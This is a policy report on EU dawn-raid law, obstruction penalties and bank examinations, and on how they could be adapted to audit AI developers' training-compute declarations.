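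On 16 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that emails between colleagues on a company's system are protected communications even when they are entirely about business (*Inspections by a competition authority*, 2026). An authority may still seize them at business premises without a court's prior approval if they relate to the subject of the inspection, the law strictly limits the power, and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards. The Court also counted the prosecutor's approval in favour of the Portuguese system, because the prosecutor was independent and could limit the length and scope of the search.

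Officials do, however, need approval from a court or an independent administrative body before they access data on phones, computers and other storage devices that people use for both work and private life, because the contents can reveal a great deal about the owner's life. In *New CJEU guidance on dawn raid powers and seizure of business emails* (2026), Arthur Cox expects competition authorities to welcome the judgment, but this exception could be awkward for them because it might cover almost any manager's phone. The judgment concerns a national authority, but it rests on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the Commission.

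Norway, which is outside the EU, took the opposite approach in April 2026. The Supreme Court's appeals committee held by two votes to one that tax auditors may in some circumstances copy the contents of a personal phone that probably contains business information, according to Raa and Matre in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*.

### Whether a judge should approve first

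Review after a raid can't make officials forget what they have read. The companies in Vinci argued that, even if a court returned their documents, the authority would have had time to study them and decide what to investigate next. Review can also be slow, as BRD found. A judge asked to authorise a raid can refuse or narrow it before any harm is done.

Having to persuade a judge also forces officials to commit to their reasons. In a separate opinion in Vinci, two judges drew on American Fourth Amendment law to argue that officials must state their suspicion before the search, because otherwise they could justify the intrusion by what they happened to find. The same judges doubted that a warrant could limit a computer search very well. Police looking for a rifle have no reason to open a small drawer, but investigators often can't tell whether a computer file is relevant until they have opened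 it.

The judge in Vinci approved the raid two days after receiving the request, so the delay that authorities usually object to can be short. A better objection to warrants is that the judge hears only the authority's side and sees only its evidence. In Commission cases the national judge can't even see the file. A company may get more protection from a later hearing in which its lawyers can dispute the facts and point to particular documents. Warrants also make less sense for audits in which officials can't use force. In Bernh Larsen, the Norwegian government argued that its auditors didn't need a judge's permission because they couldn't proceed if a taxpayer refused.

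In compute audits, the case for a warrant is strongest when officials arrive unannounced, suspect a false declaration and want to copy staff messages. It is weak when they schedule a visit to compare a declaration with billing records. A legislature could require a warrant for the first kind of inspection and leave the second to court review.

### What a compute inspection law would need

EU AI law has its own clause on court authorisation for the AI Office, but any inspection power over developers, European or national, has to meet the standards in these cases. The Italgomme judgment is the most useful guide because the European Court of Human Rights listed what Italy's law should contain. Adapted to compute, the list would require:

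- published conditions for an inspection, such as a discrepancy of a stated size or selection under a binding method
- written reasons for inspecting this developer, and limits on the models, periods and records that officials may examine
- an explanation to the developer, at the latest when the inspection begins, of the reasons, the scope, its right to a professional adviser and the consequences of refusing
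- safeguards against indiscriminate access, or at least against keeping and using unrelated material
- a court challenge that is open whether or not the authority goes on to find a breach, with a quick and binding interim ruling before the inspection ends.

Scheduler logs, invoices and power readings should cause few problems under Article 8, since they reveal little about anyone's private life beyond which engineer started which job. Messages are harder, because the best evidence of whether staff believed their own estimate may be in a chat on an engineer's own phone. After the Portuguese cases, an EU law would have to provide for a court or independent body to approve access to that phone, and inspectors would be wise to get approval before they arrive.

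The mixed-archive rule would matter at a host's premises, where some records may cover several customers. Cloud companies normally keep customers' stored files apart, so inspectors could open only the developer's area, but a scheduler log for a shared cluster may list every customer's jobs. Under the reasoning in Bernh Larsen, inspectors could examine the whole log without relying on the host to pick out the developer's entries, though they would have to delete or return the other customers' entries.

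Sealing a disputed copy, as the Norwegian auditors did, would preserve the evidence without letting officials read it before a judge had ruled. But the Norwegian tax office held the tape for almost six years while the companies litigated. A developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a compute law would need to give the court a deadline of days or weeks.

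## How a European Commission dawn raid works

During a dawn raid, European Commission inspectors copy a company's records but do not confiscate the originals. They spend most of their time searching emails and files, and if they can't finish at the company's offices, they may take a sealed copy to Brussels and continue there. Staff have to answer factual questions about the subject of the inspection, but the company doesn't have to admit an infringement. Inspectors also can't examine some of the company's correspondence with outside lawyers.

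The Commission's powers come from Articles 19 to 21 of Regulation 1/2003. Its explanatory note, which has no legal force of its own, describes how inspectors use them.

### Arrival

The inspectors prove their identity, show a written authorisation with their names on it, and hand over the inspection decision. Someone at the company signs for the decision, which confirms only that the company received it. Officials from the national competition authority may come too, with the same powers as the Commission's staff.

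The company may call its lawyers, but the inspection is lawful even if none attends. According to the European Commission, the inspectors can enter, deliver the decision and choose the offices they want to work in without waiting for a lawyer. They will wait a short time for one before opening records, sealing rooms or asking questions.

From the moment it receives the decision, the company must preserve evidence and tell its staff to do the same. This duty continues after the inspectors leave. The Commission can fine the company for obstruction, which can include careless deletion.

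### Securing the data

An employee can delete a mailbox in seconds, so inspectors need the IT department's help early. The inspectors can make the company block individual user accounts, disconnect running computers from the network, remove drives and provide administrator access. They can also make it switch on a "litigation hold", a function in many email systems that stops users from permanently deleting messages.

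The company has to provide people who can explain how its systems work and run specific commands on them. The inspectors may ask for log files showing how those people carried out their instructions. These logs matter because the inspectors rely on the company's own employees to retrieve evidence against it.

The inspectors may search servers, laptops, phones, backup tapes and cloud services. They may also search employees' own devices if the employees use them for work and the inspectors find them on the premises. The Commission wrote this part of the note before the July 2026 judgment on devices with both work and private uses, and will probably have to change its practice.

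Inspectors can open cloud accounts from a computer in the inspected office, wherever the cloud company keeps the data. *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids*, an article by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, cites the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners that the Commission inspected under its foreign subsidies rules. At a preliminary stage, the General Court rejected the argument that the Commission could not demand access to data outside the EU. However, inspectors can't capture data that nobody can reach from the premises.

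### Searching and copying

Inspectors usually search a copy of all or part of a drive, which the Commission calls an "authentic duplicate". Their forensic software makes the copy, which can include recovered deleted files, and then lists the words in every file and where they occur. With this index, an inspector can search hundreds of thousands of documents for a competitor's name or a product code, read the results and mark the relevant ones. Company representatives may watch the search but not interfere.

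Inspectors may keep a laptop under their control until the inspection ends, but it doesn't leave the building. They often return it sooner, once they have a readable copy.

Before the inspectors add anything to the case file, the company can review their provisional selection. It can object that a document is privileged, contains sensitive personal data or falls outside the inspection's subject. The selection may include material the inspectors were not looking for, because they can export an item whole. If one attachment to an email is relevant, they may take the email and all its other attachments.

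The Commission asks the company to sign a list of the selected items and gives it a copy of those items, usually on a USB stick. The inspectors leave with two identical encrypted copies. The Commission's *Inspections* page has a demonstration of such a stick, including a file with the data's hash value. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the data. Changing a single letter in any document would produce a different hash, so either side can check later whether anyone has altered the evidence.

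Finally, the inspectors wipe their own equipment so thoroughly that no known technique could recover the company's data.

### Seals and sealed envelopes

A raid often takes several days. The inspectors may seal an office or a cabinet overnight with a sticker that shows whether anyone has tried to remove it. The company is responsible for keeping each seal intact, and the inspectors record its condition when they take it off.

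If the inspectors have not finished the search when the visit is due to end, they can put a copy of the remaining data in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. The Commission invites the company to attend when officials open the envelope and search its contents. It may instead return the envelope unopened, or leave it with the company and come back for an announced visit. The company can claim back extra costs that result solely from continuing the inspection in Brussels.

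After raiding the cable maker Nexans in 2009, the Commission took sealed copies of computer data to Brussels, opened them on 2 March with Nexans' lawyers present, and reviewed them for eight working days. Nexans argued in court that the Commission could examine records only on the company's premises. In 2020 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that inspectors could continue elsewhere if they had good reason and respected the company's rights as they would have on site.

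### Private homes

The Commission may inspect the homes of directors and other staff under Article 21, but the conditions are stricter than for offices. It must reasonably suspect that the home contains business records that could help prove a serious infringement. It must also issue a separate decision explaining that suspicion and get a national judge's approval.

Inside a home, inspectors may examine and copy business records, but Article 21 does not let them seal rooms or require explanations. McCann FitzGerald notes that authorities are inspecting homes more often as more people work from home.

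### Questions and interviews

Inspectors may ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents related to the subject of the inspection. They might ask what an abbreviation means, who attended a meeting or where a department keeps its files. When the Commission has ordered the inspection by decision, the company must give complete and accurate answers. Any fine falls on the company rather than the employee.

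The inspectors may record the answers to their questions, and the company receives a copy. If they question someone who wasn't authorised to speak for the company, such as an engineer, the Commission sets a deadline for the company to correct or add to what that person said. The Commission keeps the original answer on file alongside any correction.

Under Article 19, the Commission may interview anyone who agrees, in person, by phone or online, but it can't fine a person or a company for declining. At present, it can compel spoken answers only during an inspection. At other times it has to send written questions, which the company's lawyers can help to answer.

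### The limits of self-incrimination

A company must provide the Commission with facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting one. The Court of Justice set out this rule in 1989, after Orkem, a French chemicals company, claimed a right to withhold answers that would help the Commission's case in an investigation of a suspected plastics cartel.

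The Court allowed questions about meetings between producers and who attended them. It struck down questions about the purpose of measures to support prices, and others that would have made Orkem admit taking part in a price-fixing agreement. Orkem had received its questions in writing, but the same limit applies to oral questions during a raid.

In a compute inspection under these rules, an official could ask which jobs ran on a cluster in July, how many chips each one used and where the developer's utilisation figure came from. The official could not require the company to answer "Did you leave out the July run to stay below the threshold?" This would make it harder to prove a breach that depends on what staff believed. Inspectors would need drafts and messages written at the time to show that staff knew their estimate was wrong.

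Individuals have stronger protection if they could be punished themselves. In DB v Consob (2021), an insider-dealing case, the Court of Justice recognised a right to silence for people facing penalties of a criminal nature. This right rarely matters in Commission raids because the Commission fines companies, but it could matter if a country made false compute declarations a crime.

### Which lawyers' advice is protected

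Legal privilege protects some communications between a client and a lawyer from inspection. In 1979 AM&S Europe, a zinc producer, refused to show Commission inspectors some of its legal papers. The Court of Justice ruled in 1982 that EU law protects written communications with a lawyer if they serve the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent, meaning not employed by the client. The lawyer must also be entitled to practise in an EU country or, now, elsewhere in the European Economic Area.

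Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, tried to extend this protection to its own lawyers. During a 2003 raid near Manchester, inspectors copied two emails between the general manager of its subsidiary Akcros and an Akzo lawyer who belonged to the Netherlands bar. Akzo argued that the bar's rules made the lawyer as independent as an outside one. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010, holding that employed lawyers are less independent than outside ones because they depend on their employer financially and are too close to its business.

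Companies object that the rule discourages managers from asking in-house lawyers whether a plan is legal, which is when advice could help most. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*, another law firm's account, reports that eight respondents to the consultation on reforming Regulation 1/2003 asked the EU to protect in-house lawyers' advice.

If an inspector and a company disagree about whether a document is privileged, the inspector may not read it to settle the question. The General Court set out the procedure in its 2007 Akzo judgment. A company that explains why a document is privileged can refuse even a quick look if that would reveal the contents. The inspectors can then put a copy in a sealed envelope, which the Commission may not open until it has formally rejected the claim and given the company a chance to go to court.

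Suppose an AI developer's in-house lawyer had written in an email that a long stretch of reinforcement learning probably counted towards the threshold, and the developer left it out anyway. Under Akzo, inspectors could read that email. They could also read the same advice from an American law firm if none of the lawyers who gave it could practise in Europe.

### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

Regulation 1/2003 took effect in 2004, before most companies used cloud storage or chat apps. The European Commission describes the regulation's tools as designed for paper-based investigations (*EU Antitrust procedural rules*). The Commission held a public consultation from 10 July to 2 October 2025, after an evaluation that began in 2022 (*Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). The consultation asked about three new inspection powers. McCann FitzGerald counts 75 responses from 73 stakeholders, most of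 whom had conditions or objections.

With a preservation order, the Commission could require a company to keep particular information without first raiding it. Supporters thought this would be less intrusive than a dawn raid and would clarify what a company had to keep. Critics replied that companies already have a duty to preserve evidence, and worried about IT costs and data held outside the EU. Hogan Lovells also reports a concern that the threat of penalties would lead companies to keep far too much.

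In a remote inspection, inspectors could examine all of a company's business records, wherever it stored them, without visiting its offices. The Commission explained that these inspections need not be entirely virtual, since officials could work in Brussels with company representatives in the room. Some respondents expected remote inspections to save time and travel, while others thought the costs would only move elsewhere. Respondents had put the cost of a current inspection, including a continued review in Brussels, at up to €300,000.

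Most of those who rated how off-site inspections would affect companies' rights of defence expected a negative effect. They wanted a formal decision, a defined scope, lawyers present and a complete record of what the inspectors did. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* adds that companies were worried about their trade secrets. This concern seems reasonable, because staff can see what an inspector copies in the office, but remote access is harder to monitor unless the system records every query.

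A new power would let the Commission summon people to interviews and require them to answer questions. It already has interview powers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. Respondents said that companies seldom refuse to make staff available, but one lawyers' association admitted that its members advise clients against interviews because they are "less predictable" than written answers. From the Commission's point of view, that is a fair argument for the new power. Respondents wanted advance notice, a lawyer for both the company and the individual, protection against self-incrimination and a chance to correct the record.

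The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The plan was to consult the European Parliament in late 2026 and have member states reach agreement from 2027. McCann FitzGerald expected the new rules to apply in 2028 at the earliest, but the apparent delay makes that date doubtful.

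The European Commission's call for evidence for the reform, *Consultazione Commissione UE 10 luglio 2025* (2025), proposes the same legal basis as the existing regulation, Article 103 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers competition law. The reform would therefore not give the AI Office any new powers, but it would show how EU lawmakers think remote inspections should work.

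### Which steps would work on a cluster of AI chips

The inspectors' methods for securing data would transfer well to audits of AI training compute. On arrival, inspectors could have the company turn off automatic deletion of old entries in the scheduler log and block the accounts of administrators who can edit it. They could then watch an engineer run the command that exports every job since a given date. Even a log of several million jobs would normally fit on a USB stick, and both sides could later use its hash to check that the copy had not been altered.

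Questioning staff on the spot would be just as useful, because engineers often give computing jobs names that mean nothing to an outsider, and the person who started a job can explain it in a minute. The sealed envelope would help too, because specialists in Brussels might need weeks to compare the log with invoices and power readings.

Keyword search would be much less useful, because it could find a message in which someone worried about the 10^25 threshold but not a training run that nobody discussed. To find such a run, inspectors have to compare totals from different records. Suppose a developer's invoices show 12 million chip-hours on H100s and its scheduler log accounts for only 9 million. At the Commission's figure for that chip's peak speed and 40% utilisation, the missing 3 million hours could have supplied about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors would need a specialist to work out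 what the chips had been used for.

Copying everything to sort later would also fail. A cluster might store 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), which would take about three months to copy at 10 gigabits per second. The copy might also include the weights of an unreleased model, which a thief could use without anything else from the developer. Inspectors would do better to copy the logs and record only the size and hash of each weights file.

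Disconnecting or sealing the machines that run AI workloads would be hard to justify, because it could interrupt a training run or cut off customers. It would also reveal little about past activity, since a chip's memory holds only its current work. The machines worth securing are the ones that store the logs and their backups.

The requirement that data be accessible from the premises could be the most serious obstacle. A developer might train its models in Texas and have only sales staff and lawyers in its Dublin office. If nobody in Dublin can log in to the cluster or its records, inspectors could search the whole office and find only emails about the training run.

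## Obstruction of inspections and its penalties

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. In four of the best-known cases, the fines were between about 0.06% and 0.25% of turnover, although the Commission could have fined the same companies up to 10% if it had proved a cartel. Regulation 1/2003 covers negligent as well as intentional obstruction, so a company may be fined for an employee's mistake.

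### Broken seals

In May 2006, four Commission officials and six from Germany's competition authority inspected the Munich offices of the electricity company E.ON Energie. They could not finish in a day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room, stuck a seal across the door and its frame, and took the key with them. E.ON later told the Commission that 20 other master keys opened the door.

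By the next morning the seal had shifted about two millimetres, and the word VOID, which appears when someone peels the sticker off, showed all over it. E.ON denied breaking the seal, arguing that the sticker was past its shelf life and that a cleaning product or damp air could have caused the marks. It commissioned three expert opinions and submitted sworn statements from 20 keyholders that they had not been in that part of the building or had not opened the door. The Commission obtained the same product from the cleaning company, tested it on the seals, and fined E.ON €38 million in January 2008.

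E.ON lost in the General Court in 2010 and again on appeal. In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room, because a broken seal is enough to cast doubt on the evidence behind it. Once the Commission had shown that the seal was broken, E.ON needed evidence for its other explanations. The Court disagreed with its Advocate General, who, according to Agence Europe's *Broken seal* (2012), had recommended annulling part of the General Court's judgment because that court had not properly assessed the size of the fine for itself.

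Suez Environnement, a French water and waste company, handled a similar breach very differently. In April 2010, on the second morning of an inspection at its subsidiary Lyonnaise des Eaux, officials found a broken seal. The companies admitted that an employee had broken it but said it was unintentional. The Commission took their quick cooperation into account and fined them €8 million (Agence Europe, *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal*, 2011). The companies do not appear to have appealed.

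### An unblocked account and deleted messages

The Czech energy group EPH obstructed an inspection of its Prague offices in November 2009 by interfering with email accounts. On arrival, the inspectors had the IT department block the accounts of several key people by setting new passwords that only the inspectors knew. On the second day they found that someone had changed one password back, giving the account's owner access again. On the third day they learnt that an employee had asked the IT department to divert emails arriving in blocked accounts to a server, where the inspectors would not see them.

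Mondaq's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Suez for alleged breach of a seal* also mentions the opening of this case, under the name of J&T Group, an investment group that then part-owned EPH. The Commission fined EPH and a subsidiary €2.5 million in 2012. The General Court dismissed their appeal in 2014, holding that the Commission needed to show only that the inspectors had lost exclusive control of the account, not that anyone had altered or deleted an email.

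International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, was part of the same fragrance investigation as Symrise. During the raid in March 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission's forensic specialists noticed the deletion when they examined the phone. IFF admitted the deletion and helped recover the messages, so the Commission halved its fine to €15.9 million. IFF does not appear to have challenged the fine in court.

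### What obstruction costs and what it can save

Each company's turnover determines the most the Commission could have fined it, for obstruction and for a cartel.

| Company | Fine for obstruction | Share of turnover | Maximum for obstruction (1%) | Maximum for a cartel (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | €38 million | 0.14% | about €270 million | about €2.7 billion |
| Suez Environnement | €8 million | about 0.06% | about €140 million | about €1.4 billion |
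| EPH | €2.5 million | about 0.25% | about €10 million | about €100 million |
| IFF | €15.9 million | 0.15% | about €106 million | about €1.1 billion |

In the E.ON case, the Court of Justice justified the fine partly by the need to deter companies from breaking seals, since a company that removes evidence from a sealed room might escape a fine of 10% of its turnover. By that reasoning, E.ON's fine of 0.14% of its turnover looks low.

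Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion expects a cartel fine of €500 million if the case against it succeeds. Deleting one folder would cut the chance of the case succeeding from 80% to 50%, reducing the expected fine by €150 million. The maximum fine for obstruction would be €100 million, and a fine at IFF's rate would be €15 million. On these figures, the company would expect to save money by deleting the folder even if the inspectors were certain to notice.

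The Commission can also punish obstruction by increasing the cartel fine. In 2007 it added 30% to Sony's fine in a videotape cartel because one employee had refused to answer questions during the inspection and another had shredded documents. But the Commission can do this only if it still has enough evidence to prove the cartel.

None of this shows that the four companies profited. The Commission's investigations of E.ON's electricity business ended without a fine in 2008, when E.ON promised to sell its high-voltage grid and some of its power stations. The French water investigation closed in 2013 without a finding against Suez. Neither outcome proves that anyone removed evidence, and the Commission may be unable to determine whether anyone did once a seal has been broken.

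Daily penalties are more effective than a one-off fine against a continuing refusal, such as a refusal to open an account, but they can't restore a deleted file. Under the EU's foreign subsidies rules, they can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*. At that rate, they would exceed the maximum one-off fine after 73 days.

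### Temu's inspection in Dublin

The Commission's case against Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform, concerns requests that the Commission believes the company failed to answer, rather than a broken seal or deleted message.

From 2 to 5 December 2025, European Commission officials carried out an unannounced inspection at the Dublin premises of WhaleCo, the subsidiary that runs Temu in the EU. Ireland's competition authority assisted them, according to Irish Legal News' *Temu accused of obstructing EU foreign subsides inspection in Dublin* (2026). The Commission had indications that Temu might have received support from governments outside the EU. It was acting under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which allows it to investigate whether such support distorts competition inside the EU.

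On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent WhaleCo and its owner, PDD Holdings, a Statement of Grounds, the document that sets out why it may impose a fine. Its preliminary view was that Temu had failed to comply with several basic requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*. The requests included:

- information on how Temu organises and manages its EU business
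- information on the IT tools and systems it uses for that business
- specific books and records about its EU activities.

The Commission said that these requests were customary early in an inspection and that, without the answers, inspectors could not review sources that might have been relevant. This was the first Statement of Grounds the Commission had issued over a company's cooperation under the regulation, according to In Principle's *The FSR in practice* (2026).

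Temu (2026) rejected the findings the next day. It said it had "cooperated fully and complied with all the requests" during the inspection, and denied receiving any subsidies that distort the EU market.

Temu can examine the Commission's file and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can impose a fine of up to 1% of turnover. For a company with PDD's 2024 revenue of about €50 billion, the maximum would be around €500 million. The subsidy investigation continues separately and could lead to measures to correct any distortion.

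The Commission does not appear to have decided the obstruction case by early December 2026. It has since acted against Temu under a different law. In November it preliminarily found that Temu had broken the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal and unsafe products, as Euronews reported in *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026).

The outcome will matter for compute audits because inspectors would have to begin with the same questions. They can't ask for a scheduler log until they know which clusters the developer uses, which software schedules the jobs and who administers it. If the Commission's view prevails, a developer that withheld this information could be fined without proof that it had hidden a training run. Temu's denial also shows why inspectors should put each request in writing and note when the company answered, since the two sides may later disagree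 about what happened.

### What a company may refuse on the premises

Inspectors can demand only data that the company can reach, and the scanner maker Nuctech is testing which data that includes. During inspections in Poland and the Netherlands in April 2024, it refused to open several local employees' mailboxes because its parent company kept the emails on servers in China.

The EU courts twice refused to suspend the Commission's demands, mainly because Nuctech had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech's lawyers defended a company's freedom to structure its own IT systems, according to Crofts' *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (2026). In May, China's Ministry of Justice and other authorities forbade anyone to help carry out the demands, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The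 General Court had not ruled on the main challenge by mid-June. Until it does, a company that can access data abroad but refuses to hand it over takes a considerable risk.

### Signs of obstruction in a computing cluster

Deleting entries from a scheduler log usually leaves traces. Many schedulers number jobs in order, so the deletion leaves a gap in the numbering. The machines that ran the jobs also keep their own system logs, and the host's invoices and power readings would no longer match the remaining entries.

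A developer that runs its own data centre could hide a deletion much better, because its administrators may be able to edit all of these records. Gaps can also be innocent, since some clusters automatically delete old entries to save space. Inspectors should therefore check how long the system keeps entries and when someone last changed that setting. A developer that shortened the period from two years to 30 days just after receiving a request for information would need to explain the change.

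Stopping a job during the visit leaves a clear trace. The scheduler normally records when the job ended and often which account cancelled it, and the site's power use falls suddenly if the job was large. The reason for the stop is harder to establish because large training runs are often interrupted. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. But a hardware fault should leave an error message, and a deliberate cancellation may leave a username. Stopping the job would prevent inspectors from measuring its utilisation directly, but would not change how much compute it had already used.

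Cutting off remote access also leaves a record, but often one that the inspected company controls. In May 2015, tax investigators with a warrant entered Uber's Montreal office. Staff in San Francisco remotely logged off the office's computers, and the investigators left without the records they wanted, Bloomberg reported in 2018. The system that controls employees' logins would normally record such a change, but the record may be at headquarters, under the control of the people who made the change. Inspectors can gather their own evidence by having an employee log in as soon as they arrive and noting which systems open. If the same login fails an hour later, they can show that something changed.

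When an employee tells inspectors "I don't have permission", the only trace is the inspectors' note of the answer. The answer may well be true, because careful developers let few people administer a cluster. Inspectors can compare it with the employee's login history and the current list of permissions, then ask who does have access. If the employee used the scheduler the week before and lost access on the morning of the inspection, the company has cut off access and the change should be in the records. If nobody in the office ever had access, there may be no obstruction, even if the developer arranged its permissions with inspectors in mind.

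Fines alone may not deter a developer from deleting logs, for the same reason they may not deter a cartel. A compute law could reduce the benefit of deleting them by presuming that unexplained chip-hours went into the model under investigation. In the earlier example, the 3 million chip-hours missing from the log could have supplied 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that developer had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would raise the total to 1.23 × 10^25 and put the model over the EU threshold. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as records showing that the chips had been serving customers.

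## On-site examinations of banks

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank without suspecting it of anything. In the euro area and the United States, examiners visit as part of routine oversight, select loans and other items, and check the bank's reported figures against the underlying records. That makes bank examination a better model than the dawn raid for catching a compute declaration that is false but looks correct on paper. But someone also has to make the bank fix the problems examiners find, and nobody did so in time at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023.

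### Inspections by the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, more than 100 in total. Its powers come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013). Under Article 10, it can demand information from a bank or from a company to which the bank has outsourced work. Article 11 allows it to examine and copy books and records and to ask staff for explanations. Article 12 allows it to enter business premises for any inspection necessary for its supervision.

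Each inspection requires an ECB decision (Better Regulation, *Article 143 ECB decision to conduct an on-site inspection under Article 12*, 2014). Like a Commission inspection decision, it states the inspection's subject and purpose, but it doesn't have to state a suspicion. The ECB's Supervisory Board drafts the decision and the Governing Council adopts it.

If national law requires a judge's permission, the ECB must apply for it under Article 13. The judge has the same limited role as in a Commission inspection, and can ask what grounds the ECB has for suspecting an infringement, even though an ordinary inspection doesn't require any suspicion. This rarely matters because banks rarely resist. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaching a decision, ten times the Commission's limit for obstruction.

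Banks normally get at least five working days' notice of an on-site inspection, under the rules collected in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026). They often know much earlier, since the ECB gives each bank an outline of the coming year's supervisory work. An inspection can also take place without notice when that is necessary for it to be effective. The ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections* confirms this and adds that inspectors may interview staff of any seniority.

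The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes how an inspection runs. During preparation, the head of mission, who leads the inspection, requests documents and data and meets the bank's managers. The team then works at the bank, usually for several weeks. It interviews staff, follows procedures from start to finish to see whether they work as described, and examines samples of loan files. The bank can comment on a draft report before the team completes the final version.

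The officials who supervise the bank day to day then take over and send it a follow-up letter listing what it has to correct and by when, and the bank replies with a plan. For severe weaknesses found on site, the ECB also uses legally binding measures, according to the results of its 2025 supervisory review (ECB, 2025).

In its annual report on supervision for 2025, the ECB counted 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Forty of the inspections concerned credit risk and 22 concerned IT. The inspections and model investigations led to almost 63% of the corrective measures the ECB issued to banks that year. The ECB planned to introduce shorter, more targeted visits in 2026.

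### Examinations in the United States

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have statutory power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have similar powers over other banks. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

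Since 1991, US law has generally required a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months. Smaller banks can be examined every 18 months instead if they have enough capital and good ratings, and in 2018 Congress raised the size limit for this to $3 billion in assets. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They call a serious problem a "matter requiring attention", and the bank's board must address it.

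The OCC assigns resident examiners to the largest banks. Each examiner works on one bank all year, traditionally from a desk inside it. They get to know the bank's systems and staff, but they can still miss problems. In 2012, when traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6 billion, the OCC had around 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation later found that the OCC had received reports that the traders had repeatedly breached their risk limits, but had not investigated the breaches.

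US regulators have narrowed their examinations since 2025. From January 2026 the OCC dropped fixed examination requirements for smaller banks that were set by its own policies, not by law, and let examiners set the scope according to each bank's risks. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal criticism largely to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

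The new approach would be a poor fit for compute audits. An error in a compute figure does not harm the developer's finances, and much of what an examiner would need to check is procedures and documentation.

### How examiners test a reported number

Suppose a bank reports €2 billion of business loans and classes 3% of them as non-performing, meaning that the borrower is more than 90 days late or unlikely to repay in full. An examiner picks 100 loans that the bank classes as healthy and opens their files. Each file should contain the contract, the payment history, the borrower's recent accounts and a valuation of any collateral. If a borrower has paid nothing for five months, the bank has misclassified the loan and has probably overstated its capital.

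The examiner also takes late payers from the payment system and looks for each of them in the report. This shows whether the bank has left any out, which the examiner can't learn by checking whether the records support the report's entries.

Examiners often review the largest or riskiest loans rather than a random sample. This turns up more errors, but they can't assume that the rest of the portfolio has the same error rate.

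The ECB and national authorities used file reviews on a large scale in 2014, just before the ECB took over supervision. They reviewed loans to more than 119,000 borrowers at 130 banks and extrapolated some of the results to loans they had not checked. They concluded that the banks, all of which already had outside auditors, had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion.

Some reported numbers also depend on a model. Many large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Examiners compare past predictions with the defaults that followed, check the input data, and repeat parts of the calculation. In 2025 these investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, and the ECB considered almost half of them severe. Banks had requested more than 90% of the investigations, usually to get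 a new or changed model approved, so they had a strong incentive to fix problems in their models beforehand.

A compute examiner could use the same tests. The developer would provide a list of the jobs that make up its declared total, and the examiner would look up some of them in the scheduler log. The examiner would then pick other jobs from the log and chip-hours from the host's invoices, and ask the developer where they appear in the declaration or why it excluded them. Working from the records to the declaration matters more here, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold gains by leaving jobs out.

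An AI developer's equivalent of the bank's model is the spreadsheet or script that converts chip-hours into FLOP. Suppose a developer calculates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by assuming 45% utilisation, then lowers the assumption to 35%. The total falls to 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, though nothing about the training run has changed. An examiner would ask for the measurements behind the 35% figure and find out who approved the change. Silicon Valley Bank made a similar change to one of its risk models.

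### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later as customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. More than 90% of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

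On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with California, published a review of its own work in April 2023. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review. It found that examiners had seen many of the weaknesses:

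- In November 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank planned for a shortage of cash.
- In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight and the bank's risk management.
- In August 2022 they downgraded its management and began work on an enforcement agreement.
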